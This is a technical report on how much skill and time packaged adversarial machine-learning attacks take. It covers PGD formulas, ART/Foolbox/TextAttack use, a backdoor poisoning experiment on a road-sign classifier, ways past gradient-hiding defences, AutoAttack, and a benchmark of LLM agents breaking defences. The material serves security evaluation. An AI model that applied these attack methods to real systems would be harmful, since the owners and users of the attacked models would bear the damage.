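Projected gradient descent is a standard evasion attack for someone with white-box access, and CleverHans, Foolbox and ART all include it. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*, describe it as a repeated form of a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step. For an attack that limits how far each pixel value may move, one update is:

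xₜ₊₁ = clip( x + project( xₜ − x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)), ε ), x_min, x_max )

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the original image and y its correct label.
- xₜ is the altered image after t steps. The first one, x₀, is either x itself or a random point within the limit.
- f is the model, and L is the loss that the attack tries to raise.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient. It holds one number for each pixel value, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises.
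- sign keeps only the direction, as +1, 0 or −1.
- α is the step size.
- ε is the limit on the total change to any pixel value, and project cuts any larger change back to +ε or −ε.
- clip keeps every value within the valid range, from x_min to x_max.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. A value that starts at 0.99 stops at 1.00 because the scale ends there. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the program updates all of them at every step. To make the model choose a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

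The example on the PyPI page for Foolbox runs an attack in six lines. The user imports the library, loads a model, wraps it with the range of valid pixel values, selects the attack, lists limits on the size of the alteration (ε) and calls the attack on a batch of labelled images. The wrapper lets the library request predictions and gradients in the same way from any supported framework. The call returns the altered images and a record of which ones the model misclassified. The example lists eight values of ε, from 0 to 1, and the results at 0 show which images the model already got wrong.

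The user therefore writes none of the update formula. For this attack, that is a modest saving. PyTorch and similar frameworks calculate gradients anyway, and an expert could write the remaining loop quickly. The saving is larger for the Carlini & Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where x′ is the altered image, the first term measures the size of the change, and ℓ is zero only once the model gives the wrong answer with the required confidence. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. ART's version runs a search for c around a second search for x′, and first converts the pixels to a scale without upper or lower bounds so that it does not have to clip them. Nicolae and colleagues note that researchers previously often had to read the original papers and compare several implementations of the same method. Someone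 who chooses this attack from ART still writes only a few lines.

### How TextAttack builds an attack on text

Text needs a different approach because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. TextAttack builds every attack from four parts. The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for example by changing the model's label. Constraints rule out unacceptable changes, such as replacing a noun with a verb. The transformation generates possible changes, and the search method selects which to try and in what order.

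A recipe is a ready-made combination that reproduces a published attack. The TextFooler recipe succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. It replaces words with others of similar meaning and the same part of speech, and uses a numerical measure to check that the new sentence stays close in meaning to the original. It ranks the words by their influence on the model's answer and changes the most influential ones first.

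TextAttack's PyPI page lists 21 recipes, and the user can run one with a single command that names the recipe, the model and the number of examples. In a Python program, according to the documentation, the user passes the wrapped model to the recipe's build function. Most recipes need only the model's output, but a few, such as HotFlip, use gradients and so require white-box access. The search generally relies on the score for each label, so it has much less to guide it when a service returns only the winning label.

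Someone who wants a new attack can replace one part and keep the other three. This is easier than building an attack from scratch, but choosing a suitable replacement is closer to the adaptation that the smart-card rules reserve for experts.

### The tasks that remain

A successful function call is only part of an attack on a working product. The table divides the whole attack into tasks and lists the rating factors each task mainly affects.

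| Task | What the library does | Rating factors |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attack algorithm | Does it | Expertise, time, equipment |
| Getting access to a model | Leaves it to the user, but can help build a substitute | Knowledge of the target, window of opportunity |
| Preparing the data and wrapping the model | Helps | Time, expertise, knowledge of the target |
| Choosing a realistic limit | Leaves it to the user, apart from default values | Expertise, time |
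| Tuning the attack | Helps | Time, expertise, equipment |
| Spotting a failed run | Helps with obvious errors | Expertise, time |
| Delivering the input to the real system | Leaves it to the user, but can simulate some conditions | Window of opportunity, equipment, time |

**Access.** The dozens of trained models that come with TextAttack are for practice and comparison. ART's wrapper for query-only access needs only a function that sends an input and returns the prediction, but the attacker still has to find a service or device that will answer enough queries. ART's extraction attacks can use the answers to train a copy of the model, which the attacker can then use as a substitute.

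TextAttack downloads a matching dataset for each of its built-in models. An attacker with a different target has to find suitable inputs and describe the model correctly to the library. The ART wrappers that Nicolae and colleagues document need details such as the range of pixel values, the position of the colour channels and any preprocessing. The Keras wrapper assumes that the model outputs probabilities unless the user specifies raw scores. A wrong setting here can spoil the gradients without stopping the program. Cankurt's review presents basic use of ART as wrapping the model, picking an attack and running it, but lists the need for framework expertise as a limitation.

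ART's users have to choose a realistic ε, the limit on how far each input value can change. The early version that Nicolae and colleagues document set ε to 0.3 by default for the fast gradient sign method. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each can move by 30% of the range, which people would easily notice. If they run from 0 to 255, each can move by only about a thousandth of the range, and the attack will probably fail. ART can also increase ε step by step until the attack fools the model, but the attacker still has to judge whether a person would notice the change or a camera would record it.

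For text, the limit is harder to judge. TextAttack's developers examined two leading synonym-swapping attacks and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to preserve grammar and meaning, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. A word-swapping example on TextAttack's PyPI page changes "finish line" to "finish bloodline". An attacker trying to get spam past a filter might accept such a sentence, but one who must avoid raising a human reader's suspicion would have to check the output or choose stricter settings, and would then succeed less often.

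**Tuning.** The CleverHans function for projected gradient descent requires a step size and a number of steps as well as the perturbation limit ε. Poor choices can severely weaken the attack. For example, ten steps of 0.001 can move a pixel value by at most 0.01, so an attack that starts from the original image never gets near a limit of 0.03. Defaults help, but they may be set for speed rather than strength. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacement words, considers 8 candidates for each position, where the original paper used 48. According to the TextAttack documentation, the lower number keeps the running time manageable, and users can raise it if they accept much slower attacks.

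**Failed runs.** Foolbox reports which images fooled the model, CleverHans offers optional sanity checks, and NewReleases' *ART 1.6.1* notes list added checks for invalid combinations of settings. These features catch malformed inputs and impossible settings, but they don't explain a low success rate, which could mean that the model is robust, that the step size is too small or that the wrapper describes the model wrongly. To find the cause, the user has to know roughly how a working attack behaves, for instance that its success rate should rise as ε grows. A proficient person could learn to check this, but a layman would probably accept the first result.

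**Delivery.** An attacker can often type altered text straight into the target service, but someone has to print an altered road sign and put it up, and the camera's view of it keeps changing. ART's patch attack helps by calculating a printable image. By default, it varies the image's rotation by up to 22.5 degrees and its size from 10% to 100% during the calculation, according to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation. Other modules simulate changes in brightness, contrast, noise and blur, and the toolbox's full documentation also lists an attack that uses a laser beam. The simulations can reduce the number of physical trials, but they do not include the target's camera.

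Given these tasks, proficient seems the better default level for a toolkit user. To attack somebody else's model, the user has to load or query it, describe it correctly and interpret the results. This takes working knowledge of machine learning, though not the ability to devise the attack. A layman could copy TextAttack's one-line command to fool a built-in model, but that would harm nobody. The layman level becomes plausible when someone else has already wrapped the target model and tuned the attack to it, as in a finished script for one popular product.

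### Defensive purpose and use by attackers

The developers of all four libraries present them as tools for testing and strengthening models. Nicolae and colleagues intend ART to help researchers create defences and developers deploy them, and Papernot and colleagues designed CleverHans to help developers add defences to their models. This work requires attack code. In adversarial training, a common defence, developers generate altered inputs with the same functions an attacker would call, then train the model to classify those inputs correctly. Morris and colleagues promote TextAttack partly by saying that anyone can try adversarial training with a few lines of code. The ART project now addresses both "Red and Blue Teams", security terms for people who simulate attacks and people who defend against them.

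The same features support the argument that the code also helps attackers. Rauber and colleagues write that they designed Foolbox to make attacks easy to apply "even without expert knowledge". The software cannot verify that the person wrapping a model owns it, and ART's and CleverHans's licences let anyone use and modify the code. Defenders of publication can fairly reply that the methods were already in research papers, but that reply is weaker for proficient attackers than for experts, who could have implemented the papers anyway.

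The developers' intentions don't affect a feasibility rating, because it measures what the attacker needs. But if a manufacturer uses a toolkit to find and fix a weakness, the packaged attack may stop working on that product, and the analyst should rate the attack that would work on the improved version. The existence of a free testing tool does not make an untested model harder to attack.

### Why code does not reveal working time

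Inspecting a toolkit's code can show that a task has become shorter, but not how long a person needs for the rest. Foolbox's six-line example has only a placeholder where the model is loaded and no code to prepare the images and labels. Filling those gaps could take minutes for a familiar public model, but weeks for a model taken from a device in an unusual format with undocumented preprocessing.

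The number of lines is therefore a poor basis for the elapsed-time score. Under the car standard, the same six lines could score 0, 1 or 4. An analyst also can't tell from the code how many runs failed before one succeeded, or how much the user already knew. The analyst needs records of people or programs carrying out the attack, with the target, hardware and starting skill stated.

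## Measured time, computing power and success of packaged attacks

Researchers have measured how long packaged attacks take to run on known hardware, but not how long people spend using them. Most runs took minutes on a single graphics card, which counts as very little effort under all the rating schemes. But a toolkit shortens running time less than any other part of the work, because a packaged attack performs much the same calculations as a hand-written one.

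### A backdoor attack on a road-sign classifier

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, set out to measure the damage an attack on a neural network does and the effort it takes. They followed ISO/IEC 27004, a general standard for measuring information security, and used ready-made attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They attacked a small network that sorts 30-by-30-pixel images of German road signs into 43 classes. It has about 1.4 million parameters, calculated from the layer sizes they list.

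Schröder and Breier used a backdoor attack, a kind of poisoning in which the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the finished model links the pattern to a label the attacker chose. The model might then classify a stop sign with the trigger on it as a speed limit sign. They poisoned half the training images, picked at random, and made label 10 the target. They left the network without countermeasures because they wanted to find the greatest possible damage and the least possible effort.

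Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06. The run took 1,037 seconds (just over 17 minutes) on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor, 16 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Ti, a consumer graphics card. It used 9% of the processor and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier also counted 21 steps, meaning sub-goals the attacker has to reach. Ten concern what the attacker must know, six concern the attacker's goal, and five concern steering the model towards a specific or random label.

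Schröder and Breier refused to merge time, computing resources and steps into one value for effort. Seconds, megabytes and steps have no common unit, so a total would need conversion rates, such as the number of seconds that equals one step. They had no basis for choosing these rates, and no measurements of other attacks to show what counts as a high value for each quantity. Attack-potential schemes have such rates, but committees set them by agreement rather than deriving them from data.

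The damage measures were easier to combine because they all run from 0 to 1. Schröder and Breier subtracted each of four scores from 1 and added the results. They report a total of 4.62, but four such values can't add up to more than 4. Recalculating from the scores they list gives 3.89. The error doesn't affect the figures for effort.

The 17 minutes are machine time and include training the road-sign network. In many real poisoning attacks the victim trains the model, so the attacker would spend less machine time but would have to wait for the victim to train and release a new version, which could take months. The measurement also leaves out the hours someone spent installing ART, preparing the images and choosing the settings.

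The step count doesn't reflect the work that a toolkit saves. Schröder and Breier derived the steps from the attacks in ART, and their examples include choosing a backdoor, implementing an optimisation function and training a substitute classifier. An ART user still has to choose the backdoor, but the library already contains the optimisation code. Someone who wrote the whole attack by hand would go through the same 21 steps. The count also gives a step that takes a minute the same weight as one that takes a week.

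The experiment assumes that the attacker can alter half the training data, but no library provides that access. An attacker might publish a poisoned dataset and hope that a carmaker uses it. If the carmaker collects its own images, the attacker needs an insider or a break-in. Under the car standard, difficult access adds 10 points and confidential knowledge adds 7, so an attack that scores zero for time, expertise and equipment could still reach 17 points, which is medium feasibility.

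The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. A useful backdoor leaves the model accurate on unaltered images, so its owner notices nothing. Schröder and Breier give separate scores for the original data and the poisoned data, but none for the poisoned model on unaltered images, so the model might have failed a routine check before anyone installed it in a car.

The 17 minutes of machine time score 0 under Common Criteria, the car standard and the smart-card rules, and the graphics card is standard equipment. The experiment doesn't show how much expertise an attacker needs, because researchers in the field ran it.

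### The same attack in different libraries

A single run can't show whether another library would have done as well. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 evasion attacks under the same conditions. They took the code from Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and three other libraries, and added the inventors' own versions where available. All the attacks use gradients and therefore need white-box access. *TransferBench*, by Brau, Pintor and colleagues, is a separate benchmark for attacks that work through substitute models.

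Cinà and colleagues attacked five models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and four for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. One model in each group had no defence. They kept each attack's default settings, with a few exceptions, and counted any wrong label as a success. Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. A simple attack uses one of each per step, so it gets 1,000 steps.

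To rank the implementations, they needed a score that didn't depend on one choice of the limit ε. They therefore plotted robust accuracy against ε for each attack. A stronger attack brings the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. They also constructed an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any implementation had found. An attack's optimality on one model is:

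ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

- ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images.
- ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the ideal attack leaves no image correctly classified.
- A is the area under the attack's curve, from 0 to ε₀.
- A* is the area under the ideal attack's curve over the same range.

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 2, so that ρ · ε₀ = 1.8. If A* = 0.6 and A = 0.9, the optimality is (1.8 − 0.9) / (1.8 − 0.6) = 0.75. An attack that matches the ideal on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. Cinà and colleagues average each attack's optimality over the models and call this global optimality. The ideal depends on the attacks in the test, so adding a stronger attack can lower the scores of all the others.

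They measured efficiency separately, by counting passes and timing runs on an NVIDIA V100, a graphics card for data centres. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and AdvLib is a smaller attack library. If a row names several sources, their versions performed similarly, and the figures are for one of them.

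| Limit applies to | Attack | Source of the code | Images fooled with no limit | Global optimality | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | APGD | Inventors, AdvLib | 100% | 97.5% | 711.5 |
| | APGD | ART | 94.5% | 77.5% | 390.0 |
| | Projected gradient descent | AdvLib | 100% | 93.2% | 281.8 |
| | Fast gradient sign method | ART, CleverHans, Foolbox and two others | 97.6% | 62.9% | 7.9 |
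| | Carlini & Wagner | ART, AdvLib | 86.2% | 62.5% | 2,314.4 |
| Euclidean size of the whole change | DDN | AdvLib, Foolbox | 100% | 92.9% | 278.0 |
| | DeepFool | Foolbox | 98.6% | 40.6% | 21.2 |
| | DeepFool | ART | 84.9% | 32.3% | 317.8 |

With no limit on the change, an attack could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so 100% in the column for images fooled doesn't show whether a person would notice. Anything below 100% suggests a problem with the attack or its settings. Optimality is the better guide for an attacker who needs a small change. The fast gradient sign method ran about 90 times faster than the best version of APGD, and an attacker who doesn't mind visible changes could use it alone.

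It is unclear whether the times in seconds cover one batch of 128 images or the whole test set. If they cover one batch, the best APGD would take about 15.6 hours for all 10,000 test images, which make up 79 batches. An attacker altering a single image needs minutes in either case.

Members of the AttackBench team also wrote AdvLib and some of the highest-ranked attacks, including DDN. Their code is public, so others can check the ranking. AttackBench reports 815 experiments, but the itemised runs add up to 650.

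### Faults in the packaged versions

The best-known result from AttackBench is that APGD performs poorly in ART. When the limit applies to the sum of all the pixel changes, Cinà and colleagues report that global optimality drops from 90.9% with the inventors' code to 26% with ART's. They traced the drop to ART's default of restarting the attack from five random points, where the inventors' code uses one. The restarts use up the passes, so the attack stops before it has tried smaller changes.

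That comparison probably overstates the fault. The 90.9% comes from a variant of APGD designed for this limit, while the 26% comes from the general version. Outside the benchmark, an attacker can also run the program for more than 2,000 passes. The table's figures of 97.5% and 77.5% are directly comparable, so the gap between them is a fairer estimate of what an ART user loses by keeping the defaults.

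The inventors' code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, with a limit on the largest pixel change, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97% and the inventors' version 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two use different loss functions by default. ART's version of DeepFool needed 1,341 backward passes, compared with 255 for Foolbox's, which helps explain why ART's took 15 times as long. ART's version also fooled the model on fewer images.

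Some packaged attacks crashed. Foolbox's version of the FMN attack went out of bounds while trimming a change back to the limit. The TorchAttacks library's version of DeepFool failed on a whole batch if one label had an unexpected number. Users can see that a crash is a problem, but a bad default is harder to notice because it produces a weak result that looks normal.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a follow-up published in December 2025 by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, cautions against relying on off-the-shelf attacks without thorough validation. They are mainly concerned about people who test their own models. Faulty attack code may mislead a tester for years, but an attacker who sees it fail can try another library and may lose only an afternoon.

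The AttackBench runs are useful evidence on expertise because a proficient person following a manual would also begin with the defaults. Most of the default attacks in the table succeeded on nearly every image when the size of the change didn't matter. However, the benchmark helped them by searching for the smallest workable ε and keeping the best altered image from the whole run, which a plain library call may not do. Many implementations return only the last image. Diagnosing the restart problem required people who could read the code and knew how APGD should behave.

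A proficient user can therefore probably get some packaged attack to work on a model with no special defence, but may not find the smallest change to the input that works. Finding out why a run was weak is closer to expert work. The published ranking reduces the need for that expertise, because a user can look up which library has the best version of an attack instead of finding it by trial. Cinà and colleagues designed their online leaderboard to take in new attacks without rerunning the old ones, so it should become more useful over time.

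The team has since released the benchmark as a package, which Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, in *AttackBenchLib*, describe as modular and user-friendly. Their example is a short script that loads a model and 1,000 test images, runs APGD and prints the success rate. Setting up the package may take longer than running it. Users have to install AdvLib by hand, and sometimes another attack package as well. The DeepRobust library works only with Python 3.9 and an old version of SciPy, a package for scientific computing. Two of the listed attack versions are "not functional yet". The setup would take an experienced programmer an hour or two, and a layman might give up.

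### Attack costs and training costs

In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), Meyers, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, while model builders need polynomial time. The experiments behind this result used several standard datasets for anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual data.

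Computation that grows polynomially with the size of a problem can increase much faster than computation that grows linearly. If the attacker's computation grows linearly and the builder's grows with the square of the size, a problem ten times as large requires 10 times as much computation from the attacker and 100 times as much from the builder. The attacker's relative advantage would then widen as models and datasets grew.

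*A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to money. According to the thesis, attackers in this study could spend a few cents to compromise models that cost several dollars to train, and 8-bit graphics processors produced more robust models than the usual 32-bit ones, at lower cost. Another paper in the thesis compares the time a model takes to train with the time it survives under attack, so that developers can reject designs early if they favour the attacker.

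A feasibility rating uses only the attacker's side of these comparisons. An attack that costs 5 cents against a $5 model has the same cost ratio as one that costs $50,000 against a $5 million model, but the second attacker needs far more equipment or time. The results support an equipment score of 0 for attacks on small models, but they can't simply be scaled up to large ones. The few cents cover only computing, and ten minutes of a programmer's time would cost more.

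If an attacker can spend one cent to undo every extra dollar a manufacturer spends on training, retraining a larger model is a poor way to raise the attacker's score. Limiting access to the model may add more points for less money.

### Attacks assembled from parts

Toolkits began by packaging published attacks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) broke attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, of which 568 were previously unexplored. TextAttack uses a similar idea for text.

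A program that can generate every combination of attack parts complicates the expertise score. Choosing which part to replace would normally be expert work, but a proficient user can instead run all the combinations and keep whichever works best. Sheatsley and colleagues needed expertise to work out the parts, but someone with their code does not need to repeat that work.

Brute force takes little computing time. AttackBench measured about 280 seconds for several attacks that used 1,000 steps. If all 576 combinations took that long on a comparable model, one graphics card would finish them in about 45 hours. Under Common Criteria and the car standard, that time adds 1 point to the score, while moving from expert to proficient removes 3, so by this rough estimate brute force benefits the attacker.

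Most of the 568 unexplored attacks may be weaker than the eight that researchers already knew. Trying every combination also requires a copy of the model or unlimited access to it, so an attacker who can send only a few hundred queries before the service blocks the account couldn't work this way. The search also can't find an attack that needs a part nobody has written.

### From running time to elapsed time

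The table converts the measured running times into points for elapsed time, assuming that running the attack is the attacker's only task. The last row uses the 45-hour estimate.

| Run | Running time | Common Criteria and ISO/SAE | Smart-card rules: identification / exploitation | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor on road signs (Schröder and Breier) | 17 minutes | 0 | 0 / 0 | Standard |
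| Best APGD on CIFAR-10 (Cinà and colleagues) | 12 minutes | 0 | 0 / 0 | Standard |
| Carlini & Wagner on CIFAR-10 (Cinà and colleagues) | 39 minutes | 0 | 0 / 0 | Standard |
| All 576 combinations, estimated | 45 hours | 1 | 2 / 4 | Standard |

The equipment level follows ENISA's list of standard equipment rather than its price bands.

Elapsed time in the rating schemes is much broader than running time. For one person with one computer, it is roughly:

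elapsed time = preparation + (number of runs × running time) + checking + delivery

Preparation includes obtaining the model and making it work with the library. Users usually run an attack more than once, adjusting the settings between runs, but repeated runs alone seldom add points on the coarser scales. An attacker could repeat the 17-minute backdoor run 83 times within 24 hours and still score 0 under Common Criteria. Under the more sensitive smart-card rules, a fourth run raises the exploitation score from 0 to 3 because the total time passes one hour.

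Running time is a lower bound on the time an attack takes only if the attacker has to perform the run, and a follower who copies a finished adversarial image doesn't. An attacker with several graphics cards can run many attempts at once, so the total machine time may be longer than the elapsed time. Analysts should therefore use the time taken by the longest sequence of runs that must follow one another, rather than the total hours across all cards.

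These experiments can't show how many points packaging saves, because none of them compares people doing the same task with and without a toolkit. An expert's handwritten version of APGD would make about as many passes as the library version and would also score 0 for running time. Packaging saves time before the first successful run. To measure that saving, researchers would have to give the same target to people of known skill, let some use a library and others only the paper, and time both groups until the attack worked.

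Without such a trial, the rating depends mainly on the analyst's estimate of preparation time. Suppose an attacker spends six weeks extracting a model from a car's control unit and converting it to a format that ART accepts, then runs an attack for 17 minutes. Elapsed time scores 17 points under the car standard. If a public copy of the model cuts preparation to an afternoon, elapsed time scores 0, even though the program and its running time are the same.

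## Tests of packaged attacks against defended models

A toolkit user can usually get a packaged attack to work on an undefended model, but the same attack often fails on a defended one. Sometimes the defence has made the model harder to fool. Often it has only disrupted the calculation that the attack depends on, and someone who redesigns the attack can still fool the model. Whether the attack should still score points for expertise depends on who can do that redesign.

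### How a defence hides gradients

If the gradient is zero, missing or misleading, a white-box attack has no reliable direction in which to change the image, and the model looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. Some defences process the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding its values. Others change the image at random before each classification, so a gradient computed for one random change is wrong for the next. Others pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

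A gradient can also disappear through ordinary rounding errors. Suppose a model gives a score z_y to the correct label and z_o to the only other label. With the usual loss function, the gradient is

∇L = p_o · (∇z_o − ∇z_y), where p_o = 1 / (1 + e^(z_y − z_o))

Here p_o is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. If the correct label leads by 5, p_o is about 0.0067. That is small, but projected gradient descent still works because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but it raises the lead to 500 and lowers p_o to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so the attack cannot change the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model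 with this problem. An attack with the usual loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while other attacks brought it down to about 40%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to attackers with white-box access, and none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven hid their gradients. Athalye and colleagues redesigned the attacks and broke six of these seven completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the better known of them still classified 47% of the altered images correctly. A failed library attack could therefore mean either that the defence is robust or that it hides its gradients.

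### Thirteen defences and thirteen adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all defence papers included a test with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the papers had claimed. Because they didn't choose at random, the result can't be used as a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported every defence they selected, and every developer who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

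The attacks used only well-known techniques and were simpler than those in the defence papers. The hard part was choosing among the techniques. For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code, hypothesised which component was weak, wrote a loss function to suit it, and revised the attack after each attempt. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

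The smart-card rules would count this as expert work, even though a proficient person could have downloaded most of the parts. Expertise was not always enough to break a defence. The developers were researchers in the same field who had tried to break their own models, often by reusing an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence.

Both teams published their attack code, so anyone who meets one of these defences today is a follower with a working attack.

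### AutoAttack

In the same year, Croce and Hein packaged part of this expertise in AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks on each image and counts a success if any of them fools the model. Two are versions of APGD, one with the usual loss function and one with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores, so a hidden gradient doesn't affect it. The settings are the same for every model, so the user has nothing to tune.

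Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For one model that recognises handwritten digits, the reported robust accuracy was 64.25%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0%. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the defence's developers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation.

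The table gives the accuracy of three of these models, all trained on CIFAR-10, under each attack separately and under all four together.

| Model | No attack | Claimed under attack | APGD, usual loss | APGD, second loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Model whose gradient rounds to zero | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
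| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately destroys the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. FAB had no effect on it, so someone who had picked that attack from a library would have concluded that the defence was perfect. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5%, and the same person could have run it without knowing why FAB failed. For defences like this one, AutoAttack lowers the expertise required from expert to proficient.

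AutoAttack's developers call it a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. Three of its four attacks use gradients, so the full set requires white-box access. It keeps changes to the input within a numerical limit, so its results don't cover attacks such as a sticker on a sign. Defences with a random element need a modified version, in which Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 calculations, left out FAB and changed Square Attack. That version reduced accuracy below the claimed figures in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven, but the user has to recognise that a defence is random to know to use it.

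Stronger attacks than AutoAttack may also exist for a particular model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, lists the best known accuracy of each beside its accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That study also presents a program that assembles a set of attacks from AutoAttack's components, so that a researcher does not have to choose them.

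### Signs of a failed run

An attacker who can tell that a run has failed knows to try something else. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- A single-step attack works better than one that takes many steps.
- A query-only attack works better than a white-box one.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even with no limit on the change.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack finds nothing.
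- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

The k-Winners-Take-All row in the table shows the sign for query-only attacks, since Square Attack did better than all three gradient-based attacks. Anyone who can run two attacks and compare the results could notice this, so checking for the signs takes less skill than fixing the attack.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list of five signs as a sufficient test, although a defence that adds random noise can hide its gradients without showing the usual signs. An attacker who finds none of the five may give up on a model that a specialist could still break.

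Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, went further and automated the diagnosis with six indicators that a program can compute from the attack run. They paired the indicators with a protocol for applying fixes. In tests on more than 15 models in three fields of application, they found two previously undescribed kinds of failure that affected many popular attack implementations. When a message identifies the fault and suggests a remedy, a proficient attacker can do some of the work that would otherwise require an expert. But Pintor and colleagues designed the indicators for researchers checking their own evaluations, and did not test whether a less experienced person could use them to repair an attack.

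### AutoAdvExBench

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) doubted that anyone could automate adaptive attacks, and they were largely right about fixed programs such as AutoAttack. An agent built on a language model, however, can read a defence's source code, write an attack, run it and revise it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such agents do this. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both studies.

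The search for defences to include in the benchmark began with about 612,000 research papers and narrowed them to 211 that described distinct defences and linked to code. Most of that code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work on each paper, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. The benchmark uses the 46 papers whose code did run, which gave 51 implementations. It also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, which implement similar ideas in code written to be easy to read.

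The agent receives the paper, the source code, a working version of the defended model, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image. It has to return altered versions of the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps a human attacker would take: it gets the model to run, obtains a usable gradient, tries a single-step attack, and extends that attack to many steps. They published its results in March 2025. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added newer models in July.

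| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is uncertain because the March version gives both 6 and 9 broken defences out of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap between the columns is far too large for this to matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 were almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. An analyst who relied on the exercises alone would have overrated both models and missed this difference.

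Much of the gap comes from ordinary software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and completed the attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore happened before it had to deal with the gradient. None of the models in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because they kept calling functions that this old version lacks. These problems require patience and programming skill, so an agent that is better at programming should overcome many of them without knowing any more about attacks.

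Some failures concerned attack technique. When the model ran but its gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it a paper describing how to break the defence did not significantly help.

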